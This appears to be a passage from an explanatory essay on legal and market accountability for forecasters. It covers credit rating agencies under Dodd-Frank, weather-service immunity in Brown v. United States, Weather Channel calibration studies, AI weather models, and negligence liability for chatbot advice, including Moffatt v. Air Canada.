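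Records of actual ratings also show no consistent advantage for one payment model. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with each of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer large downgrades, but it was also more likely to reverse a change. Investors reacted more strongly when an issuer-paid agency changed a rating. Because the comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of who pays from the effects of Egan-Jones's other characteristics.

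Competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies may be more useful than either model alone. Xia, whose research the CFA Institute (2014) summarised, found that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in a company's credit risk once Egan-Jones, which investors pay, also covered the company. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch, another issuer-paid agency, gained market share, ratings from S&P and Moody's became more favourable to issuers and less informative. Issuers can take their business to another agency they pay, but an investor-paid agency doesn't compete for their fees and can expose a flattering rating.

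### Opinions, experts and the frozen market

American agencies were largely safe from civil lawsuits before 2010. They argued that ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. To overcome this defence, an investor had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate, and few cases reached trial.

Congress tried to change this in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 933 let investors bringing a securities fraud case rely on evidence that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation of the bond, which shifted attention from the agency's opinion to the work behind it. The act also required agencies to disclose how accurate their past ratings had been, and allowed the SEC to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of bonds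 if its ratings of those bonds were inaccurate.

Another section, 939G, repealed Rule 436(g), which had exempted recognised rating agencies from expert liability under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 makes experts liable for misleading statements they have allowed a company to include in the registration statement it must file to sell bonds to the public. After the repeal, a company could quote a rating in that statement only if the agency consented to be treated as an expert.

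The rating agencies refused to let sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans, disclose the ratings. SEC rules required sellers to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, but they could not legally do so without the agencies' consent, so the market froze on 22 July 2010. Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans, as the Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes.

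The SEC's staff relented the same day. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, announced that issuers could leave ratings out of their registration statements for six months. The staff did this through a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement, and Ford's sale went ahead. On 23 November the staff extended the promise indefinitely, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter*. The letter did not cover ordinary corporate bonds, but the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the disclosure rule applied only to asset-backed issuers, so other companies could leave the ratings out.

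So the agencies kept their business without accepting the liability. The Massachusetts attorney general objected that the SEC had other ways to reopen the market, such as recognising new agencies willing to accept liability (Hamilton, 2011). The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and nine other organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it.

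The episode shows a practical limit on making forecasters liable. A frost service facing a large new liability could likewise stop publishing in the valley, and if growers needed its forecast to get a loan, they would soon ask the regulator to lift the rule.

### Payments and judgments after the crisis

Lawsuits were more successful than the new rules. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle suits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its structured-finance ratings. The federal suit covered ratings from 2004 to 2007. Attorney General Eric Holder said the company's leaders had more than once ignored senior analysts who warned that S&P had given top ratings to products that were not performing as advertised.

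The payment equalled about a year and a half of profit for S&P's parent company, according to the NZ Herald. The parent stressed that the settlement contained no findings that it had broken the law (National Mortgage Professional, *S&P Announces $1.37 Billion Settlement With U.S. Justice Department*, 2015). CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, separately obtained $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's. These sums are large enough to matter to an agency, but they came eight years or more after the ratings. Most rested on allegations of deception, so an agency that was merely careless might not have had to pay.

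The European Union created a right to damages in 2013, when it added Article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies. An agency is liable if it breaks one of the listed rules, on matters such as conflicts of interest and methods, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also show that the breach caused the loss and that it was reasonable to rely on the rating. Issuers can sue too, so an agency could in principle owe damages for a rating that was too low. Because national law defines terms such as gross negligence, the same conduct may lead to damages in one country but not in another.

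An Australian court went further in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012). Several local councils in New South Wales had bought notes called Rembrandt, which the bank ABN AMRO had designed and S&P had rated AAA. The notes paid investors for taking a heavily leveraged bet on the creditworthiness of large companies, and the councils lost most of their money in the financial crisis. Justice Jagot of the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA, and that S&P had misled investors by implying it had reasonable grounds for the rating. S&P had relied on the bank's model without properly checking its assumptions.

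She also held that S&P owed a duty of care to the councils, even though ABN AMRO had paid for the rating and the councils had no contract with S&P. An appeal court upheld S&P's liability in 2014. The trial judge was assessing S&P's methods, so it did not matter that a AAA rating does not include a probability.

### Whether liability made ratings better

Dimitrov and colleagues examined whether the Dodd-Frank Act had improved ratings. The threat of lawsuits might have made agencies more careful, or it might have led them to protect themselves by lowering bond ratings, since investors rarely sue over a rating that was too low.

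The researchers collected 26,625 announcements by S&P, Moody's and Fitch about American companies' bonds, excluding financial firms. Of these, 18,606 came between January 2006 and the passage of the act in July 2010, and 8,019 between then and May 2012. The study counted a speculative-grade rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. It also measured how far prices moved after a downgrade, on the reasoning that investors react more when a rating contains new information.

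| Simple averages | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| False warnings, as a share of ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Change in bond price after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Change in share price after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Average ratings rose and false warnings became less common, but companies were also in better shape after 2010, with higher profits and less debt. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high as before the act. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which corresponds to an increase of about 14 percentage points in its probability. In industries where Fitch had a small market share, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. Dimitrov and colleagues see this as evidence that S&P and Moody's were protecting themselves,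 because their reputations were most valuable where they faced the least competition.

Counting false warnings is a weak test of a probability forecast, because most speculative-grade bonds do not default within a year even when the rating is right. By the same standard, the accurate frost service gave 35 false warnings on the 50 nights when it forecast a 30% chance of frost, although each forecast was correct and protecting the crop on those nights saved the owner money. The researchers found the same result when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only bonds rated B+ or lower, but in both cases they still treated a rating as a yes-or-no prediction. The act could also do little to reduce missed defaults, since no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating.

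deHaan disputes the conclusion directly. He examined ratings of non-financial companies from 2004 to 2013, and included every outstanding rating once a year as well as new announcements. An agency that leaves a rating unchanged has implicitly confirmed it, so a study of announcements alone can miss ratings that should have changed. He found that the agencies became better at ranking companies by risk during and after the crisis. Before it, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had been investment grade a year earlier, compared with none afterwards. False warnings also became less common after the crisis, even when he allowed for differences between companies.

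deHaan confirmed that people relied on ratings less after the crisis. Interest rates on loans followed the borrower's rating less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to a rating. He argues that the failures in structured finance caused this by damaging trust in the agencies' other work. Reliance on ratings began to recover in the later years of his sample, and it fell less for Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the failures. On this account, downgrades moved prices less because investors doubted them, even though the ratings had not become worse. His results don't show that Dodd-Frank caused the improvement in ratings, because the improvement began before the act passed and the agencies were also under heavy public criticism.

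The measured effect of the act also depends on which earlier period it is compared with. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, separated the years before the crisis from the crisis itself and found that downgrades had moved prices most during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues had combined the two periods, which probably explains some of the fall they found. Compared with the years before the crisis, downgrades after the act moved bond prices more for companies that were simple to assess, such as those with few lines of business. Prices for complex companies showed no significant change in their response. One possible reason is that the threat of liability led agencies to do a little more research, but not as much as a complicated borrower requires.

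Other studies do not fully support either account. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable after the act, with fewer downgrades. This is hard to reconcile with agencies becoming more cautious in general, although states were already safe borrowers. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (2018), an earlier version of the study by Jankowitsch and colleagues, did find a sign of caution in the ratings of companies. Bond prices reflected upcoming upgrades more than they had before, which suggests that the agencies had become slower to raise ratings.

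If the agencies did become harsher, borrowers bore some of the cost. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (2022) compared companies that had low ratings with similar companies that had none. After the act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less, apparently because a further downgrade would have been expensive.

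## Weather services and immunity from lawsuits

American weather forecasters have rarely had to pay damages for wrong forecasts, yet their forecasts have improved greatly. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes figures from an article by the statistician Nate Silver. The US National Weather Service's average error in forecasting high temperatures three days ahead fell from six degrees in 1972 to three by 2012. Over 25 years, the average error in predicting three days ahead where a hurricane would hit fell from 350 miles to about 100.

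A forecaster that owes no damages can still be accountable if other people can see how its forecasts turned out and respond, for example by cutting its budget, switching to a competitor or making it change its methods. None of this compensates the person who relied on a bad forecast.

### The lobster boats and the broken buoy

On 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 100 miles offshore. The National Weather Service had forecast winds of no more than 30 knots there and seas of up to 10 feet. The first gale warning came early the next morning, when the boats were already in the storm and the wind was too strong for them to turn back. Winds passed 70 knots. The *Fairwind* sank and three of its four crew died, and the *Sea Fever* lost a man overboard.

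The government kept a weather buoy on Georges Bank, but its wind readings had become erratic in early September and forecasters no longer received them. Two possible replacements had drifted away, according to *Sea Fever Corporation v. United States of America*, a brief the US Department of Justice later filed in the case. The agency in charge planned to install another buoy in January.

Representatives of three of the dead men sued, and in *Brown v. United States* (1984) the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts found the government negligent. Judge Tauro accepted a meteorologist's evidence that, with the buoy's wind readings, the Weather Service should have issued a storm warning by 10:39 on the first night. The *Sea Fever*'s captain testified that he would then have returned safely to port. The judge blamed the government for encouraging fishermen to rely on its forecasts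 and then leaving the buoy unrepaired for two and a half months without telling them. He did not treat the wrong forecast as negligence in itself. The court awarded $1.25 million, according to *Someone to Blame* (Klein, 2003).

### Why the government did not have to pay

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence. Its discretionary-function exception bars claims over an agency's use of its discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Its misrepresentation exception bars claims arising out of misrepresentation or deceit.

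In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award under the discretionary-function exception. It held that the government may decide whether to forecast at all and how much to spend on it. It reasoned that if one judge could award damages over a broken buoy, another could decide that a proper forecast required more buoys, better computers or extra staff. The court added that forecasts often fail, and that if even a small proportion of the people harmed could find a persuasive expert, the cost to the Treasury would be "both unlimited and intolerable".

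The families had relied on a 1955 Supreme Court case, which held that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse but had to take care to keep it working once sailors depended on it. The First Circuit distinguished that case because the government had misstated a fact by listing a lighthouse that was not lit, whereas the Weather Service had never said that the buoy was reporting the wind. It had made a prediction with less information than it might have had. Similarly, a frost service would misstate a fact if it reported 3°C from a thermometer it knew was broken, but not if it forecast a 10% chance of frost without that thermometer.

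The judges also feared that liability would discourage useful services. Suppose the Coast Guard can afford only one buoy to mark a wreck that needs three. If placing one exposes it to damages and placing none does not, it may leave the wreck unmarked. Some evidence supports this concern. Klein reports that government lawyers advised the Illinois State Water Survey, a state research agency, to stay away from weather predictions. The argument applies less to a company that sells forecasts, because the company can include the cost of damages in its price.

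The families also argued that the government should have told sailors about the missing wind data. The court held that this decision, like the government's spending decisions, was a matter of discretion and therefore protected from lawsuits. The fishermen had no legal right to information that might have made them trust the forecast less.

In 1987 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Brown v. United States*. Justices White and Blackmun dissented, noting that other appeals courts had refused to extend the exception to decisions about allocating resources.

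A later case suggests where the protection might end. In 2003 two pilots died when their small plane crashed, and its owner and insurer blamed severe turbulence that the Weather Service had not forecast. The US Department of Justice's 2009 brief, *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, explains the two-step test that courts apply. A court first asks whether the official had a choice or whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do. If there was a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves social, economic or political policy.

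Under a Weather Service instruction, a warning "will be issued" when severe turbulence occurs or forecasters expect it. The courts held that deciding whether turbulence was likely required judgement and involved policy questions such as cost and the danger of warning too often. Forecasters would have had a duty to send a warning only if they had concluded that severe turbulence was occurring or likely. An agency is therefore safer from lawsuits when it fails to recognise a danger than when it recognises one and breaks its own rule on sending warnings.

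The First Circuit did not rule on the misrepresentation exception in Brown. Judge Tauro had found that it did not apply because the families' complaint was about the buoy, not the wording of the forecast. He cited a Supreme Court decision holding that the exception covers financial losses caused entirely by the government's careless misstatements. An orchard owner who spent $2,000 protecting the crop after a mistaken government frost warning might well have a loss of that kind.

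Klein and Pielke (2002) conclude in *Bad Weather?* that the two exceptions would probably defeat most claims over federal weather forecasts. Even without immunity, they argue, a wrong forecast alone is unlikely to prove negligence. The law differs elsewhere, as Pielke (2012) noted when discussing the Italian case against scientists over their statements before the L'Aquila earthquake. He argued that American scientists had very little to fear. In Brazil, the authorities reportedly considered charging a television forecaster with "sounding a false alarm" after he predicted cold, driving rain for New Year's Eve and none came.

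### Private forecasters

Private forecasters have no government immunity, but a prominent case against one also failed. In 1997 Charles Cobb drowned when a storm threw him from a friend's boat. He had checked The Weather Channel, a cable television network, which had forecast no bad weather. His estate sued the network for $10 million, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the claim without a trial in *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc.* (1999).

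The court refused to create a "forecaster's duty". It reasoned that such a duty could extend to farmers who plant after a forecast of no rain, builders who pour concrete, and people who rely on traffic reports. It also held that the duty would interfere with broadcasters' First Amendment rights, and that Cobb had no contract with The Weather Channel.

Part of this reasoning is weak. The judge quoted Brown on the unreliability of weather forecasts, but Brown depended on an exception that protects only the government. He also argued that because prediction is inexact, forecasters should not be liable, but a forecaster can still be careless. The precedents on publishers gave the ruling a firmer basis. In one, a court had rejected a subscriber's claim that S&P had negligently published wrong financial information.

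The outcome is less certain when a forecaster has paying clients. Klein and Pielke found no published decision on whether a client could recover damages from a private weather forecaster for an inaccurate forecast. They expected courts to treat the forecaster like other professionals and ask whether it had used reasonable care, including methods that other forecasters accept. Baum, who has written about weather and the law, mentions a company that was liable under its contract for failing to provide promised forecasts and warnings, but such a failure is easier to prove than a careless prediction.

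Klein and Pielke describe a case in which a trading adviser and his clients accused Freese-Notis, a private forecasting firm, of issuing false forecasts of cold weather in orange groves to manipulate the price of orange-juice futures. The court found that the accusation made no economic sense, because the firm would lose customers if its forecasts were inaccurate and the plaintiffs had not shown what it stood to gain. This reasoning assumes that customers notice inaccurate forecasts and object to them, but the Weather Channel's rain forecasts suggest that they don't always.

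### Why 20% meant 5.5%

Bickel and Kim checked 169,163 of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts, made for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain on the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. There were 4,930 such forecasts, so the result was far outside the 99% band described earlier. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

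Forecasters call this tendency to overstate the chance of rain "wet bias." A frost service with the same bias could lead the orchard owner to overspend on protection. If it put the chance of frost at just over 20% when the true chance was 5.5%, the owner would spend $2,000 to avoid an average loss of $550.

Silver's explanation, in the article Curry quotes, is that people don't mind if a forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, but blame the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the forecast were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

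Bickel and Kim, whom Rose also advised, suspected that the company's editing software was the cause. Its meteorologists edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the chance of rain itself. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program counted any chance of rain up to 29% as a dry forecast, and seems to have treated all the probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

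The software could explain why the bias was worst at low probabilities, but not all of the company's errors. Eight-day forecasts, which staff rarely edited, were also about five percentage points too high on average, although seven-day forecasts were slightly too low. Removing the human editors might not have helped. The same-day forecasts they edited had a skill score of 36%, while the eight-day forecasts did worse than always giving the base rate. Some of that difference is due to the longer range, but Bickel and Kim thought the editors had added considerable skill.

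The evidence that concern about the audience affected forecasts is clearer for those near 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel intentionally avoided giving a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would think it didn't know. Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions* quotes Silver as saying that the company gave 60% or 40% instead. Rose's remark is weaker evidence, because it suggests that the company expected unbiased forecasts to be unpopular, but not that anyone deliberately raised the low probabilities. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to fix software whose errors cause few complaints.

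### Public and commercial forecasts compared

Bickel and colleagues later compared almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. The forecasts covered 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table shows the results for forecasts one day ahead. Each CustomWeather forecast covered 24 hours and the others covered 12, so rain fell more often in CustomWeather's forecast periods.

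| Forecaster | Months | Average chance given | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 47% |
| National Weather Service | April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| The Weather Channel | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | 42% |
| The Weather Channel | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | 33% |
| CustomWeather | October–March | 27.6% | 30.7% | 44% |
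| CustomWeather | April–September | 26.0% | 32.4% | 31% |

The National Weather Service's forecasts understated the chance of rain, especially further ahead. From April to September, its three-day forecasts gave an average chance of 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. The way its website displayed forecasts may explain some of this gap. The site did not show a 0% chance of rain and usually left out 10% too. The researchers counted every missing probability as zero, as they thought most users would. If many of the blanks stood for 10%, the forecasters' own probabilities were less biased than the results suggest.

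By this time The Weather Channel's wet bias had largely disappeared on average. Across all nine days that it forecast, its probabilities were about one percentage point too low, although its next-day forecasts for October to March were still three points too high. Individual probabilities could also be misleading. In the warmer months, rain fell after 84% of its next-day forecasts of a 70% chance, a higher share than after forecasts of an 80% chance.

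The National Weather Service's forecasts were more skilful than The Weather Channel's in both seasons. The Weather Service had an advantage in the west because its forecast periods began up to three hours closer to the time the researchers collected the forecasts. But it also did better in the Northeast, where the periods were the same. The researchers concluded that, in most cases, The Weather Channel added no skill to the public forecasts.

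Immunity is unlikely to explain the gap, because The Weather Channel also faced little threat of damages. The organisations differed more in their funding, since The Weather Channel needed viewers and the National Weather Service had public money. The comparison shows that a forecaster with little exposure to damages can do better than a commercial rival, but two organisations are too few to show how much the difference in funding mattered.

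### What keeps weather forecasters accurate

Weather forecasters find out quickly whether it rained or froze. In the comparison by Bickel and colleagues, two years of daily forecasts at 734 stations could provide up to 535,820 results for each number of days ahead.

Outsiders also need a record of what the forecaster said. The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to record them from its website every day. They got the rainfall measurements from a government archive. A shared international archive holds forecasts from the world's main weather centres. According to ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026), it has allowed researchers to compare those centres' forecasts for 20 years.

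Checking forecasts against outcomes can show forecasters what to fix. In evidence at the Brown trial, the acting head of the Weather Service's Boston office said that checks using buoy reports had improved its forecasts for Georges Bank. When the buoy failed, the forecasters lost both wind readings that could have helped them predict the storm and a way to check their predictions afterwards.

Professional norms matter too, and they can change after a failure. In April 1997 the Red River threatened Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could withstand a flood of 52 feet. The Weather Service predicted a peak of 49 feet. Its past errors implied about a 35% chance that water would top the levees. Although the Service was publicly funded, it did not tell the public this, because its forecasters feared that people would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood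 damaged more than three-quarters of the city's homes. According to Silver, the Service has since recognised the importance of communicating uncertainty as fully as possible.

Forecasters are also expected to limit false alarms. The Justice Department's 2009 brief cites a Weather Service policy of detecting as much severe weather as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate as low as possible. Lawsuits like Brown penalise only missed storms, so they could push forecasters to issue more warnings.

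Public funding lets the Weather Service issue forecasts that nobody would pay for, and it lets Congress hold the agency to account. According to the National Academies' *Legal, Social, Policy, and Economic Framework*, the law requires the agency to produce forecasts and make its information available. But public funding and a legal duty don't guarantee good decisions. The First Circuit left spending on buoys to Congress and the agency, which had not restored wind readings from Georges Bank before the storm.

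### AI weather models

Most of the same checks apply to AI weather models, because anyone can compare their forecasts with the same observations. ECMWF runs an AI system every day alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a newer, experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, put global AI models into operation in December 2025.

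Weather models usually start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with a recent short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes another experimental system, an AI model that skips this step and forecasts directly from observations. ECMWF now runs it in real time.

Faulty measurements can affect any of these systems. ECMWF's *Behind every forecast* (2026) explains how the centre monitors incoming data for anomalies. Such monitoring can keep bad readings out of a forecast, but it can't supply correct ones, as in the case of the fishermen on Georges Bank.

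ECMWF also tests other organisations' models. Its *AI Weather Quest* (2026) describes a contest for AI forecasts several weeks ahead, with rankings published each season and leading teams from China, Europe and the United States. The UN's World Meteorological Organization endorses the contest. Rankings may tempt teams to exaggerate, as in other contests, but they also let outsiders compare models on the same weather.

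These checks do not give someone harmed by an AI weather forecast a right to damages. If the National Weather Service published such a forecast, a court would probably treat the agency's choice of model and its spending on testing as discretionary decisions like those in Brown. It is less clear how the two-step test would apply to a forecast that went straight from the model to the public. In the turbulence case, the courts emphasised that a meteorologist had to weigh the evidence and use judgement. With no meteorologist involved, the government would have to argue that the decision to automate the forecast was itself protected.

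A private company selling an AI frost app would not have government immunity, and its subscribers would have the contract that Cobb lacked. If the app used faulty data from the National Weather Service, the company would struggle to recover its losses from the government. Klein and Pielke note that the Service provides its data "as is" and disclaims liability for how others use it.

### AI forecasts on other subjects

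Suppose the orchard owner asks a chatbot whether apple prices will fall by more than a tenth next year, and it gives a 30% chance. Because the conversation is private, outsiders can't include the answer in a record of the chatbot's forecasts. The outcome won't be known for a year, and by then the provider may have replaced the model. Some other subjects, such as sport and share prices, have daily results, but outsiders still can't check private answers about them.

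Public tests such as ForecastBench compare AI forecasts with outcomes, but the organisers choose the questions, and a model that is well calibrated on those may be less so on the questions people ask in private. Most chatbot providers also lack a weather service's public funding and its legal duty to make information available, and they need to keep their customers, as The Weather Channel does.

Giving probabilities does not by itself solve this problem. Michael Smith, founder of the forecasting company WeatherData, told Klein that probabilities protect users only if there is a long enough record to check them against, and that otherwise the forecasters are just protecting themselves.

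## Legal liability for wrong forecasts and AI advice

Many people who act on an AI forecast have no contract specifying who pays if it is wrong. In England and other common-law countries, their main claim is then in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

### What the owner has to prove

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in England must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. When the harm comes from relying on a statement, lawyers call the claim negligent misstatement or negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision about a chatbot, lists what a claimant must usually show for such a claim: a duty of care, a statement that was untrue,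 inaccurate or misleading, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

Suppose a frost service ignored a broken sensor and forecast a 10% chance of frost on a night when a careful forecast would have been 30%. The orchard owner left the crop unprotected and it froze. The service sells forecasts to growers, so it could foresee that a grower would rely on them, and ignoring the sensor was careless. The owner protects the crop above 20%, so the carelessness caused the loss. The neighbour with older equipment, who protects only above 40%, received the same forecast and lost the same $10,000 but has no claim, because the neighbour would have left the trees unprotected at 30% too.

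The owner's damages should also be less than $10,000. Courts generally try to put claimants where they would have been without the wrong, and a careful forecast would have led the owner to spend $2,000 on protection. The loss from the carelessness is therefore $8,000.

Courts are more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss not caused by injury or property damage. In England the leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's reference for a client. The House of Lords held that a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to someone who relies on it, even if the only harm is financial. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

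A grower whose crop freezes after a service fails to warn of frost may find it easier to sue than one who wastes $2,000 on fuel after a false alarm from the same service. The frozen crop is physical damage, although the weather caused it directly, while the wasted fuel is a purely financial loss.

### Why courts ask about the basis of a forecast

The untrue statement is the hardest item on the list to apply to a forecast. A forecast of a 10% chance of frost is not untrue just because frost came. But a forecaster who gives a customer a number usually implies that there are good grounds for it, and a court can decide whether there were good grounds when the forecast was made.

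The English Court of Appeal took this approach in *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976). Philip Mardon leased a petrol station after an experienced Esso representative told him that it would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. Esso had made the estimate for a station facing the main road, and never revised it after the local council refused to allow that layout and the station had to face the other way. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months. The court held that Esso had guaranteed that it had made the forecast with reasonable care, but not that the station would sell 200,000 gallons. Esso had not taken reasonable care, so it had to compensate Mardon.

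Australian consumer law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the person making it had no reasonable grounds for it. A defendant who offers no evidence of such grounds is treated as having had none. This helps claimants who cannot see how the forecast was made, including almost everyone who uses an AI system.

Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms, which does not bind courts. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya nevertheless expects judges to consider it and probably find it persuasive. Slaughter and May report that the taskforce would look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in a chatbot's output. If a frost model's forecast was wrong, a court might ask whether the developer had compared its probabilities with how often frost occurred in past springs, whether anyone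 had corrected overconfidence that this revealed, and whether the deployer had checked the weather station.

The same approach protects a careful provider when an unlikely freeze occurs. If tests over many springs show that it froze on about one in ten of the nights when the provider forecast a 10% chance, the provider has strong evidence that its forecast had a reasonable basis, whatever happened to this orchard. Calibration records are therefore useful in court as well as to customers.

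### Proving what a careful forecast would have been

Causation may be harder to prove. The taskforce warned, according to the Law Gazette, that "liability gaps" may emerge when autonomous systems make decisions and nobody can show what caused the harm. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may be unable to explain them.

A frost model is easier to examine than a human forecaster in one respect, however, because experts can rerun it with the correct sensor reading and see whether the forecast rises above 20%. If the model's answers vary, they can run it many times. The taskforce mentions such simulations, which compare different inputs or safeguards, as possible evidence.

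This works only if somebody has kept the model and the data it received that night. An AI provider that replaces its model every few months may have neither by the time of a trial. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks English courts could draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, where the defendant's failure to keep records had added to the uncertainty. A provider that deletes its logs could therefore weaken its own defence.

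Liability is also harder to establish when several firms make errors. Suppose the developer's overconfident model and the deployer's faulty sensor each lowered the forecast a little, and together they pushed it below 20%. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" one party's carelessness. Mishcon de Reya describe an alternative that the taskforce added to its final statement. When several careless parties contribute to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough that each contributed materially to the damage. English courts use this approach in some industrial disease and medical negligence cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

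The owner's own conduct can also affect the damages. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that there is a safer one. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages. It might also reduce the damages of an owner who saw ice forming on the trees at midnight but left the heaters off because the app still gave a 10% chance of frost.

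### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full fare, applied for the reduction within the week, and learned that the airline did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that gave the correct rule.

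Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

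Moffatt's case against Air Canada was unusually easy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. More importantly, the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, which the airline knew, so Moffatt could prove the error with a screenshot. If the chatbot had instead given a flight a 90% chance of leaving on time and the flight had been late, a screenshot would not have proved an error. Moffatt would have needed evidence about how the airline arrived at 90%.

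The decision establishes, at least for that tribunal, that when a company offers customers a chatbot, the chatbot's statements count as the company's own. The UK taskforce similarly concluded that an English court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A provider is less likely to be responsible for output that it merely passes on and labels as AI-generated and unreviewed. A&O Shearman notes that even then, the provider may be making an implied claim about how well it developed and tested the tool.

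Marketing can weaken such labels. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, sets out the argument that a firm selling an "intelligent assistant" offers something comparable to a human secretary, and that its duty covers information and advice of that standard. A firm that marketed a frost app as "your expert in the orchard" would face the same argument.

### Developer or deployer

In England, the company with its name on the frost app is the more likely defendant. Whittaker contributed to the statement as a member of the expert group and summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* According to his summary, the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable for careless errors, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

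The reason is foreseeability. A firm that builds software to read medical scans knows who will use it and what harm a mistake could do. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks such a firm may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to notice, and harmful. People use a general model for almost anything, so it is difficult to show that its developer should have foreseen frost damage to apple blossom. But a developer that advertises its model to farmers, or can see that thousands of them ask it about frost, will find it hard to call the use unforeseeable.

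Deployers may therefore end up in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle", liable to customers but unable to recover the money from the developer. Whether this arrangement leads to better forecasts depends on who can correct the error. A deployer can replace a broken sensor and adjust a model's probabilities against local frost records, which a distant developer could not easily do. But if the model gives overconfident answers on every subject, one correction by the developer would help all of its customers. If only deployers are liable, each is left to find and fix the problem separately.

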